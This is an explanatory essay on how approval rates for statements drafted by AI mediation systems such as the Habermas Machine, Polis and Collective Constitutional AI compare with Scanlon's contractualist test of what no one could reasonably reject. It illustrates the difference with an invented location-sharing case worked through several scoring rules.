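# Measured approval of AI-drafted statements and the test of what no one could reasonably reject

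## An approval rate and a test of justification

Language models can draft statements on behalf of a group. People write down what they think about a question, a model writes a text meant to win their agreement, and the same people rate it. Researchers often judge a machine-drafted statement by its endorsement rate (or approval rate), which is the share of participants who say they agree with it. On a rating scale, this usually means those who rate it above the midpoint. Contractualism, a family of theories in moral and political philosophy, applies another standard to the rules people live by. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable when no one could reasonably reject it, whether or not anyone does. Both standards concern agreement among people who differ, so it is easy to take a high approval rate as a sign that a statement meets Scanlon's standard.

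Some AI researchers have already adopted the philosophers' standard as a goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that the goals and standards of AI systems should be justifiable to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. Anyone who shares that goal needs a way to tell whether a given text meets it, and an approval rate is the most readily available evidence.

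### How a model drafts a statement and people rate it

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, a model trained to write statements that would maximise the expected approval of a small group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its best-known successor, the Habermas Machine, named after the social theorist Jürgen Habermas. About five participants each write a short paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model turns the paragraphs into a batch of candidate statements (32, for example). A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if counting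 votes in an election. The participants then rate and rank the top statements and write critiques of the one they like best. The first model drafts revised statements from the critiques and the original opinions, and the participants vote again, then choose between the first winner and the revised one. One question takes about fifteen minutes. The 2022 and 2024 systems needed special training, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that one could also build such a system from ordinary chatbots with suitable prompts.

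In the 2024 experiments, the endorsement question read "do you personally agree with this statement?" and had seven possible answers, from "strongly disagree" through "neutral" to "strongly agree". Approval means an answer of "somewhat agree" or higher, so a person with real reservations can still count as approving. Bakker and colleagues used the same low threshold for what they called unanimous support, which required every member of the group to agree at least somewhat. At least one of their model's candidate statements met this threshold in 40.8% of the rounds where the group had started out divided.

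That level of approval is a considerable achievement for a few paragraphs of text, but its meaning is less certain because the ratings don't include reasons. Bakker and colleagues admitted that they did not know exactly why participants preferred their model's statements, and some of the appeal may have come from better writing. They also warned that someone could misrepresent a minority by presenting a consensus text as everyone's view.

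### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon set out his theory most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes the book's formula, on which an act is wrong if it would violate any set of shared rules of conduct that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". A principle that passes this test is called non-rejectable. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* traces the quoted phrase to a 1982 essay, in which Scanlon already held that the grounds for accepting or rejecting a principle lie in how it affects a person's interests.

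A principle can pass Scanlon's test without anyone agreeing to it, although the formula ends with the word "agreement". Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, gives two reasons why Scanlon did not base the theory on what people actually accept. First, people disagree so much about morality that there may be no principle everyone would accept at once. Second, some self-sacrificing people would accept terms that are very bad for them because others gain, and under such a theory their acceptance would make it right to treat them badly. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", since it suggests that morality rests on actual or hypothetical agreement. On his view, it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

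The only objections that count are therefore complaints, which are objections a person has to a principle on his or her own behalf. A complaint has to concern what the principle does to a person, so an appeal to the beauty of a landscape or to the total welfare of society does not qualify. It also has to be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position would have it, so one individual's peculiar tastes carry no weight as such. Suikkanen's examples of the right kind of burden are physical harm, poverty, ill health, and being unable to trust other people or to make free choices.

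The test then compares complaints across the available principles. Suppose a principle puts a burden, b1, on me. Before I can reject it, I have to look at what the alternatives would do to other people. If every alternative puts a greater burden, b2, on someone else, I cannot reasonably reject the principle because of b1. Conversely, as Suikkanen explains it, the people with the strongest objections to a set of principles can reasonably reject it if there is an alternative to which no one has an equally serious objection.

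Let c(P) be the strongest complaint that any one person has against principle P. Then P is non-rejectable when c(P) is weaker than c(Q) for every alternative Q. This notation makes the test look more exact than it is. Some burdens can be measured, such as hours of pain or years of life, but Scanlon denies that the strength of a reason simply follows from such an amount, or that we have a clear idea of a reason's "weight" apart from judgements about whether it is sufficient in a given conflict. He also counts burdens beyond the immediate effects of single acts. Privacy is one of his examples. People have reason to want assurance that others will not intrude on their lives, and a principle that removes this assurance burdens them even when no one intrudes.

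John Rawls, the other main contractualist of the twentieth century, asks which principles for the general framework of society it would be rational for everyone to choose if they didn't know who they were or what their circumstances would be. Behind this "veil of ignorance", each person might turn out to be anyone, and so has to be concerned for everyone. In Scanlon's theory, by contrast, people know their own positions and have to justify themselves to one another.

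### The location-sharing case

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) proposes Scanlon's test for home assistants that may have to decide whether to disclose sensitive information about people in the household. The proposed software represents each affected person's reasons as separate arguments and checks whether one person's reasons outweigh another's, regardless of how many reasons are on each side.

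The following case is about an assistant of that sort. It is invented, and so are all the numbers in it. An AI assistant asks a user who lives alone to check in every day, and it acts when the user misses a check-in. There are two draft rules for what it should do:

- **Rule A:** the assistant sends the user's location to the user's listed relatives.
- **Rule B:** the assistant sends the location to a contact whom the user has picked in advance.

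One hundred people rate both rules from 1 to 7, and a rating of 5 or more counts as approval.

| People | Rating of A | Rating of B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 6 | 6 | Content with either rule |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | B needs an extra step, picking a contact |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | They dislike any sharing of their location |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | They are hiding from a violent relative |

Rule A has 92 people's approval (85 + 7) and rule B has 88 (85 + 3), so anyone who goes by the approval rate will adopt A.

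Scanlon's test requires a list of alternatives, and here there are three: rule A, rule B, and a rule under which the assistant never shares a location. Under A, a person hiding from a violent relative faces grave danger, because one missed check-in, perhaps due to a flat battery, could lead that relative to the door. Even on ordinary days, the person has to live with knowing that any lapse could reveal the hiding place. The people who prefer A to B can object only that B makes them pick a contact. That burden is slight compared with the severe burden A places on the three people at risk, so those three can reasonably reject A.

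The complaint of the five who dislike any sharing deserves more respect than the complaint about the extra step, because people can want control over who knows their location even when they are not in danger. But of the three rules, only "never share" would satisfy the five, and under that rule someone who collapses alone at home gets no help. Lying injured with nobody on the way is a much heavier burden than having a contact you chose learn your location. This is the step from b1 to b2. The five have an objection to B, but they cannot reasonably reject it, because their alternative burdens someone else far more. The seven cannot reasonably reject B either, because their preferred alternative, A, puts a much heavier burden on people in hiding.

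Rule B passes the test and rule A fails it, even though A has the higher approval rate. Twelve people disapprove of B, but none of them has an objection that still holds after comparison with the alternatives. Eight people disapprove of A, and three of them have such an objection.

The three can very probably still reject A under the later version of Scanlon's theory. His 1998 version ruled out adding the seven small complaints together, under what philosophers call the individualist restriction. He has since given up the strict comparison of one person against one other, but he still holds that a very small benefit may be irrelevant to a decision in which somebody else faces grave harm, however many people would enjoy the benefit.

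The approval rates, by contrast, depend heavily on who is on the panel. The 85 and the five treat the two rules alike, so only the seven and the three affect the comparison. Rule A wins as long as the people who mind the extra step outnumber the people in hiding. If eight of the hundred were in hiding instead of three, and 80 were content with either rule instead of 85, A would have 87% approval and B would win with 88%. If the three people in hiding were replaced by people content with either rule, A would rise to 95% while B stayed at 88%. Rule A is equally dangerous to a person in hiding in all three versions. Scanlon's verdict also stays the same, because the complaint is generic, meaning that it belongs to anyone in that position, including future users of the assistant who never rated anything.

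The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a chosen contact will respond to a missed check-in about as well as the relatives would. If chosen contacts often failed to respond, the person who collapses would have a serious complaint against B as well, and the choice between A and B would be much closer. The second is that one rule must cover everyone. If the assistant could instead follow rule B for most users and let each user switch sharing off, the five would have an alternative that burdens other people very little, and their complaint against plain B would be much harder to dismiss. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on the available alternatives, so whoever draws up the list of options, human or machine, has some influence over which objections count as reasonable. Approval rates also depend on which options are offered, since participants can rate only the drafts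 they see.

In a real drafting process, participants also write critiques between the first vote and the second, a stage the table leaves out. One of the three could explain in a sentence what rule A would do to someone in hiding, and the model might then replace the relatives with a chosen contact. Some of the 92 might also lower their ratings of A if they understood the danger, but critiques are private in the procedure described above, so other members would learn of it only if it appeared in the revised text. A person in hiding may also have good reason not to tell anyone about their situation.

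*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a recurring objection from critics of AI mediation that endorsement alone does not adequately measure the quality of deliberation, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. This objection concerns how groups arrive at a statement and does not address how often a popular statement would fail Scanlon's test.

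An invented case cannot settle that either, because anyone can choose numbers that make the two standards disagree. The standards probably agree much of the time, since people who would bear a heavy burden under a rule tend to rate it badly, and if there are many of them the approval rate falls. The standards can disagree when the burden is heavy and the people who bear it are few or missing from the panel. Is a case like this one typical or rare among the statements that real groups approve by large majorities?

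## How ratings become a score, and what each score does with dissent

Choosing between drafts by their ratings requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns many people's ratings into one number or one winner. The scoring rules in use differ mainly in how much a few very low ratings count against many high ones. In the location-sharing case, where rule A puts three people in hiding at risk, the same ratings make A the winner under some scoring rules and B the winner under others.

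A drafting system scores its candidate statements on predicted ratings to decide which one to show, and researchers later score the real ratings to report how well it did. These two scores can follow different rules. The Habermas Machine, for example, chooses among its candidates through a simulated election rather than by predicted approval.

### Counting, averaging and ranking

Suppose n people rate a draft and person i gives it rᵢ, a number from 1 to 7. The approval rate is the number of people with rᵢ ≥ 5, divided by n. Each dissenter lowers it by 1/n, whether they give a neutral 4 or a 1. If the three people in hiding had answered "neutral" to rule A, its approval rate would be the same, and A would still win.

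The mean rating, (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, reflects how low a rating is, but other people's smaller losses can outweigh a low rating. Switching from A to B lowers the ratings of the seven who mind the extra step by three points each, or 21 in all, and raises the ratings of the three in hiding by five points each, or 15 in all. A therefore keeps the higher mean, 5.70 to 5.64, and B would overtake it only if at least five of the hundred were in hiding. Economists call this rule utilitarian because it adds up everyone's benefit regardless of how the benefit is spread.

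An election based on rankings ignores the size of the differences between ratings. Tessler and colleagues give the Schulze method as an example of how the Habermas Machine can combine its predicted rankings. The method compares the drafts two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. A draft that beats all the others wins. Sometimes there is no such draft because the majorities form a cycle. For example, X might beat Y by 65 votes to 35, Y beat Z by 60 to 40, and Z beat X by 55 to 45. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from X to Z through Y has a strength of 60, and Z's direct victory over X has a strength of 55, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, so it wins.

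With two drafts, all this reduces to a simple majority vote. If seven people prefer A, three prefer B, and ninety have no preference, A wins. The difference between the rules affects the safety of the three who prefer B, but each of their votes counts the same as the vote of someone who would rather not pick a contact.

Tessler and colleagues use rankings for two reasons. Adding up ratings assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly, which they consider questionable. It may also reward participants who overstate how much they like or dislike a draft. Both are fair points, but rankings prevent exaggeration by discarding information about how strongly people feel, even when they report it accurately.

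### Products and the lowest rating

Multiplying ratings penalises low ones more heavily than adding them does. The geometric mean, (r₁ × … × rₙ)^(1/n), returns the product to the original scale. Switching from A to B halves seven ratings, from 6 to 3, which divides the product by 2⁷ = 128, and raises three ratings from 1 to 6, which multiplies it by 6³ = 216. B wins narrowly, by about 5.52 to 5.49. If eight people minded the extra step instead of seven, the switch would divide the product by 256 and A would win.

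This rule is often named after the mathematician John Nash, whose theory of bargaining multiplies how much better off each party would be than with no deal. A rating scale has no such baseline, and the winner can depend on where one puts the zero. If the seven possible answers were numbered 2 to 8 instead of 1 to 7, rule A would have the larger product. If they were numbered 0 to 6, A would score 0, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0, and any participant could do the same to any draft by giving it the lowest rating. The choice of zero doesn't matter for the mean, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the drafts in the same order.

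The lowest rating, min(r₁, …, rₙ), goes further still. A scores 1 and B scores 3, and no number of contented people can make up the difference. Bakker and colleagues use a single formula that covers the mean, the product and the minimum. In it, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how strongly the formula favours people with low scores:

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

W is the mean at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest score as α grows without limit. On the ratings in the location-sharing case, the winner changes from A to B at an α of about 0.8. The ratings don't determine whether α should be above or below that.

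| Score | Rule A | Rule B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approving | 92% | 88% | A |
| Mean rating | 5.70 | 5.64 | A |
| Head-to-head vote | 7 | 3 | A |
| Geometric mean | 5.49 | 5.52 | B |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 | B |

Scoring by the lowest rating gives the same result as Scanlon's test here, but only by luck. Suppose the five people who dislike any sharing of their location feel so strongly that they rate both rules 1. The alternatives and the danger to the people in hiding are unchanged, but both rules now have a lowest rating of 1, so they tie. A common refinement, which compares the next-lowest ratings until it finds a difference, would still rank B higher, because eight people now rate A at 1 and only five rate B at 1.

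The refinement also fails if the five go back to 3, the three in hiding answer cautiously and give A a 2, and one of the seven is so irritated by the extra step that he gives B a 1. A then has the better lowest rating, 2 to 1, so one irritated man's rating decides the result. The score depends on how strongly people feel, whereas Scanlon's test depends on how strong their reasons are.

Bakker and colleagues, like many researchers, call the lowest-rating rule "Rawlsian", after Rawls's argument that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. The label is loose because Rawls was judging the main institutions of a society, and he compared people's shares of basic goods such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, not their satisfaction, let alone their satisfaction with a text. The least satisfied reader of a statement on housing may be a rich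 landlord who hates a line about rent control, while a tenant with almost nothing is content with the statement. Rawls would count the tenant as worse off, but a system that maximises the lowest rating would redraft the statement to please the landlord.

### Aiming for the least satisfied participant

A system that picks the draft whose lowest predicted rating is highest should produce statements that dissenters mind less. Bakker and colleagues tested this with a system that, like the Habermas Machine, predicts each person's reaction to a batch of candidate statements, here 16. The system picked winners by the mean, the product and the minimum of the predictions, and participants rated the results. If the choice of rule mattered, each rule's winners should have scored highest when participants' ratings were combined by that same rule.

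Only one comparison differed reliably from chance, and its result was the opposite of what was intended. Statements picked for the highest mean rating had better lowest ratings than statements picked for the highest minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation that selecting by the mean already raises the lowest ratings. In their main experiments, statements selected by the mean also beat every baseline system on the group's lowest rating.

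Group size probably matters too. In a group of five, one person who answers 1 instead of 6 lowers the mean by a whole point, so maximising the mean tends to favour statements that person can accept. In a group of a hundred, the same answer lowers it by only 0.05 points. The 16 candidates may also have been too similar for any rule to find a better one. The null result is good evidence that the rule made little difference in small groups with that model, but weak evidence about large panels.

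Whose opinions the system received made a clearer difference, and a scoring rule can do little for someone whose opinion is left out. For some statements, the researchers silently omitted one or two members' opinions. On the seven-point scale, those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the members who were included, although the two groups rated the quality of the writing about equally.

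Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, take the least satisfied person into account while generating the statement. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each participant, they prompt a model with that person's opinion and record the probability it assigns to each possible next token. A participant's score for a statement is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and the statement's own score is the lowest score of any participant. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so one of their methods, beam search, keeps only the few best partial statements after each token.

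Blair and Larson tried this on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to the model that stands in for a participant, and took the highest, and so worst, figure in each group. These figures averaged 2.87 for beam search, 6.35 for the best of four complete drafts, and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine that used prompts instead of special training. Further tests were less favourable to beam search. When GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each participant's behalf, the best of 50 complete drafts did better in the worst case than beam search.

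No participants rated the new statements. In a separate check on 42 people's views about abortion, the stand-in models' probabilities matched people's real ratings only loosely, though the match improved when the models had more of each person's opinion. The "least satisfied participant" in this method is therefore the person whose written opinion makes the statement least predictable. That person may not have the most to lose. If someone in hiding wrote only "I'd rather keep my location private", the stand-in model would have no information about the danger.

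The same paper describes a lottery over statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected scores. It guarantees that no group, given control of a share of the probability proportional to its size, could do better for all its members. This protects large minorities much better than tiny ones. If the ratings in the location-sharing case stand in for the scores, the three people in hiding could claim a 3% chance of rule B, which would give each of them an expected score of 0.03 × 6 = 0.18. Rule A already gives each of them a score of 1, so by this standard they would have no objection even if A won every time.

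### Scores across opinion groups

Platforms with hundreds or thousands of participants often score groups instead of individuals. On Polis, the best known of them, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements written by organisers and other participants, and software sorts people with similar voting patterns into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis then scores a statement. Within each group, the estimated chance that a member agrees is

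(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

and the statement's score is the product of these estimates across the groups. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted yet. The score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority": one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this group-aware score to choose principles for training a language model. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements on how an AI chatbot should behave. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that training could not carry out, leaving 275. The software found two opinion groups, and the team kept the statements that scored above 0.723.

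That cut-off came from the target length of the list, not from any view about how much agreement is enough. The AI company Anthropic already trained its models on a list of principles containing 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the top-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, to make the two lists comparable. With two groups, a statement reaches 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees, or if everyone in one group agrees and 72% of the other does. A principle can therefore enter the list even if more than a quarter of one group doesn't agree with it.

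Some of the rejected statements had little support anywhere, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others split the two groups. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and the team included neither. Leaving both out avoids imposing one group's view on the other, but liberty and the common good will still conflict in some cases when the model is used. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

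The group-aware score could directly protect the three people in hiding only if they formed an opinion group of their own, which three people are very unlikely to do. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and points out that the platform can report only two to five groups. The groups reflect people's votes on all the statements together, so three people who vote much like everyone else on most statements will land in a larger group, however strongly they feel about one statement.

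The votes on the two location rules show what happens next. Polis uses a standard method, k-means clustering, which makes the members of each group as similar as possible. If it sorts the hundred people into two groups on these two votes alone, the three in hiding end up with the 85 contented people, because all of them approve of B. The seven who mind the extra step end up with the five who dislike any sharing, because all of them disapprove of B. The scores are then:

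- **Rule A:** 86/90 × 8/14 ≈ 0.55
- **Rule B:** 89/90 × 1/14 ≈ 0.07

Rule A wins by a much larger margin on this score than on the approval rate. The score does protect a minority here, but that minority is the twelve people who dislike B.

If the software had instead separated the three from the other 97, B would have won by 0.69 to 0.19. But giving the three their own group does not guarantee that B wins. With four groups, one for each kind of participant, A wins again, by 0.025 to 0.013. The seven are as united against B as the three are against A, and the formula counts a unanimous vote of seven as stronger evidence of a group's opinion than one of three.

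Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Organisers usually fix the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses this kind of score, calls it Rawlsian, and describes it as treating population groups as if they were individuals. A person in hiding would therefore appear only as a small part of the average for an age group or a region.

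Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise both platforms for dividing the participants in only one way, which may miss important splits. They also show that when groups differ in size, multiplying their approval rates can favour a statement that most of the larger group does not approve over one with the same total approval spread evenly across the groups. For example, 100 participants might be divided into groups of 70 and 30, with 60 people approving a statement overall. The product is 0.36 if 60% of each group approves, but 0.43 if all 30 members of the smaller group and only 30 of the larger group approve.

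Their alternative divides the participants once for every other statement, into those who approve of it and those who don't, and averages the results. This picks up more disagreements than one fixed division can. Rule B would still lose, however. If each location rule is scored using the split over the other one, and the two groups' approval rates are multiplied as on Polis, A wins by 0.56 to 0.35. Adding a statement such as "I am hiding from someone who might hurt me" would reveal the split that matters, but that split would be only one of many in the average, and the people concerned may not want to vote on the statement.

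### Whether people prefer sums or products

The formulas disagree, and Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which of them matches people's own sense of a fair compromise in an online experiment with American adults. Participants read about three groups of equal size and three health proposals, each with a stated benefit for each group, such as dollars off the cost of a medical visit, and chose the "best compromise". In one example, a proposal saves one group $1 and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

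When one proposal had the larger sum and another had the larger product, people mostly chose the one with the larger product. When they saw only the numbers, they chose it in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and chose the one with the larger sum in 37 (17%). Random guessing would give each a third. With charts, participants chose the larger product between 67% and 76% of the time. They also preferred it to the proposal that was best for the worst-off group when the two differed. This counts against both the plain mean and the lowest rating as models of what people find fair.

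The result may not carry over to cases like location sharing. Every proposal in the experiment left every group better off, and none put anyone in danger. The numbers described benefits that participants could compare, such as money or years of life, whereas someone may rate a statement 1 because it is dangerous, violates their principles or merely annoys them.

Moore and colleagues call the product "contractualist" because it comes from a theory of bargaining, in which the parties look for terms that all of them would accept. Scanlon's contractualism is a different theory, in which nobody has to bargain. Under the product rule, an eighth person who would rather not pick a contact tips the decision back to rule A, which could not happen under Scanlon's theory.

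The choice between a sum and a product may seldom matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing datasets of moral and social judgements, and the two disagreed in 0.7% to 1.5% of cases. They caution that these figures are rough because the rate depends heavily on the inputs. When they drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, the sum and the product disagreed about 17% of the time.

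## The case for treating approval as evidence of agreement

People usually know more about their own lives than whoever drafts a rule for them, whether a person or a language model. A woman hiding from a violent relative knows how a leaked address would harm her, and she can give rule A a 1 without a theory of justification. People who would live under a rule use this kind of knowledge when they read it and say they agree with it. This is the simplest reason to treat a high approval rate as evidence that a rule is acceptable.

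Some contractualists would welcome measured approval as evidence of agreement. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes the central idea of contractualism as different parties deliberating through a fair process and reaching principles they collectively endorse, so that no party imposes its view on the others. Scanlon doesn't base morality on agreement, but someone who holds this looser version of contractualism can see approval after a fair process as close to the goal.

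### Surviving criticism

Approval is stronger evidence of agreement when participants can criticise a draft before the final vote, because a single vote may show only that the text reads well. If someone raises a serious objection, the model can revise the text. If nobody does, their silence is some evidence that there was no serious objection to raise.

How much evidence of agreement silence provides depends on how readily people speak up. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a draft has a serious flaw that someone in the group could see. If that person would mention it 80% of the time, silence lowers the chance of a flaw to about 8% ((0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7)). If the person would mention it only 20% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to about 26%. If the group includes none of the people the draft would affect, its silence about their burden is very weak evidence.

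Supporters of AI mediation can point out that participants can object without social penalty, because they write their critiques in private and never meet. Objecting can be harder in diplomacy. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models the consensus rule of the Antarctic Treaty, under which a proposal passes unless a country blocks it. A country may stand aside because it mildly favours the proposal, or because it opposes the proposal but fears that a veto would damage future cooperation, and the official record is the same in both cases. A private rating on a seven-point scale removes most of that pressure and also records how far each person agrees.

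Other people can also check a vote. Tessler and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance and published their data, which other researchers have since reanalysed. Two philosophers who disagree about whether someone could reasonably reject a rule can exchange arguments, but they have no votes to recount. An advocate of approval might add that the philosophers are probably not the people the rule affects most.

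### The Habermas Machine experiments

The best evidence that criticism improves machine-drafted statements comes from the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine, which involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants, mostly in groups of five, discussed three questions in about an hour. They had five minutes to write an opinion on each question, and opinions averaged 65 words. They rated and ranked the system's statements before and after the critique stage.

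Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group served as the mediator, with training in writing group statements and a generous bonus for each one that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and endorsed it more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

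The mediators were not professionals, and this experiment had no critique stage with them, so it is mainly evidence about drafting. Preferring one text to another also doesn't show that either is acceptable. A person in hiding could prefer one wording of rule A to another and still be in danger under both.

The evidence on criticism comes from three further cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, who chose the winning revision over the first winning statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. People may favour a text they have put more work into, so the researchers tested this with another 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some generated using the critiques and some without them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the effort of writing them. This fits the earlier finding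 by Bakker and colleagues that people agreed less with statements drafted without their opinions.

These results support the first half of the argument, that critiques lead to better-liked statements. They give weaker support to the idea that the final statement has survived criticism. The experiments had only one round of critiques, all directed at the first winner. Participants could give the revised statement a low rating, but they could not explain in writing what was wrong with it. If the model added a clause that satisfied one person but harmed another, the second person could respond only with a rating. More rounds would fix this, and the design allows for them.

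The discussions also changed people's views on the questions themselves. Participants said how far they agreed with positions such as "taxes are too high" before and after each session, and in one cohort the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Being on the same side is different from approving the same statement. Five people who all think taxes are too high may still disagree about a paragraph on tax policy, and a divided group can approve a paragraph that describes its division well.

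Merely reading other people's opinions didn't have this effect. In a control experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and their groups ended up as divided as before. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so private mediation may be what brings people together, whether by a person or a machine.

Most of these participants came from an online platform for paid research. To test whether the results held for a more typical group, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The assembly met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, though without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Endorsement was about as high as in the other cohorts, and participants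 again preferred the revised statements. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

### What the minority weights measure

A mediator could achieve high approval by pleasing only the majority. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by measuring where each statement stood between the two sides of a question. They used a language model that converts a text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they embedded one sentence that answered yes and one that answered no, and drew a line between the two. They could then place any opinion or group statement on that line.

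In simplified form, they treated the position of a group statement, g, as a weighted average of the minority's average position, m, and the majority's, M:

g = w × m + (1 − w) × M

The weight w measures how far the text leans towards the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. On a scale with the minority at −1 and the majority at +1, this would move the average statement from 0.42 to 0.28. This is good evidence that the system did not simply cater to the majority and that dissenters' critiques affected the text.

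But a text can move towards the minority's position without meeting its objection. Suppose a group is discussing whether the assistant should share a user's location after a missed check-in, and the first draft is rule A. The model could add two sentences about the importance of privacy and still send the location to the relatives. The new text would probably sit closer to "no", but the people in hiding would be in as much danger as before. Replacing the relatives with a contact the user had chosen would remove the danger, but the text would still be a clear "yes" and might hardly move along the line.

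The minority weight would also miss the objection of the three people in hiding. Tessler and colleagues defined the minority by whether people's answers to the original question fell above or below neutral. The three are happy for the assistant to share their location with someone they have picked, so they would answer yes and count as part of the majority, even though they object to a detail of the rule.

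Outside readers' judgements were less favourable to the machine than the embedding results were. When 155 people who had not taken part compared the machine's statements with the human mediators', they found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no detectable difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The statements came from the experiment without critiques, so statements revised after critiques might have done better.

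In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the embedding measure "imperfect". Common ground often involves an idea that none of the original opinions contained, and a measure based on distance from those opinions may miss it. Rule B could be such an idea for a group that had argued only about whether to tell the relatives.

### Movement towards the majority

About 77% of the rounds in the three main cohorts began with some disagreement over the question. Minority positions often gained support, in 20% to 26% of rounds depending on the cohort, but majority positions gained it more often, in 29% to 32%.

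The difference is more notable than it looks, because minorities would have grown more often than majorities if people had switched sides at random. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could join the minority but only one could join the majority.

At least two explanations are possible. Dissenters may have found the majority's reasons convincing, in which case their later approval is better informed than their earlier doubts. Or they may have given way because they noticed they were outnumbered, which would make their approval weaker evidence of agreement. The evidence somewhat favours the first explanation. According to the 2026 paper, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority also did not shift further in that direction, so repetition alone probably wasn't the cause. But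 people may not notice when they are conforming, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

Even sincere persuasion may be irrelevant for someone who faces a serious burden. A person in hiding might raise her rating from 1 to 5 because she comes to think that most users would be better off under rule A, which would increase the approval rate without reducing the danger she is in.

### Approving a statement as a fair record

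Most participants did not think they had changed their minds. In surveys at the end of each round, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases and had not changed in 60.3%. When asked what best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement in 66.6% of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3%.

Some of these people may still have approved the group's statement, for good reasons. Tessler and colleagues suggest that participants may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair discussion, a form of "settled disagreement", even if it doesn't fully match their own views. The endorsement question asks whether people "personally agree", which ought to discourage this reading, but a statement can report the disagreement itself. Suppose a draft reads, "Most of us want the assistant to tell relatives, but some of us fear that this could put people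 at risk." A person in hiding could honestly give this a 6, because every word is true. Her 6 would show that the group had listened to her, but not that she approved of rule A.

The 2026 paper develops this point with an idea from linguistics. The common ground of a conversation is what the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe it. On this account, a group statement may declare shared values or set out what the group agrees and disagrees about, as a starting point for a later vote or negotiation. Tessler and colleagues intend the system's statements as proposals for further discussion, not as binding policies.

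This is a sensible purpose, and it makes high approval easier to interpret as long as the statement remains a starting point. But the approval rate can mislead when someone reuses it for another purpose. If 92% of people approve a description of their disagreement, a company cannot infer that 92% accept the rule most of them favoured. It would have to ask them about the rule itself.

### Fairness and blandness in larger groups

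Tessler and colleagues answer doubts about their system's fairness by setting out what fairness would require of each of its three parts. The simulated election should give everyone's ranking equal weight, which it already does, and its designers could change the voting rule if they wanted to amplify a minority. The model that predicts the rankings should be equally accurate for everyone, but it may not be, because language models can misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest letting participants see and correct the system's predictions. The model that writes the candidate statements should produce a range that reflects the range of opinions, but the 2024 system had no special mechanism for this beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

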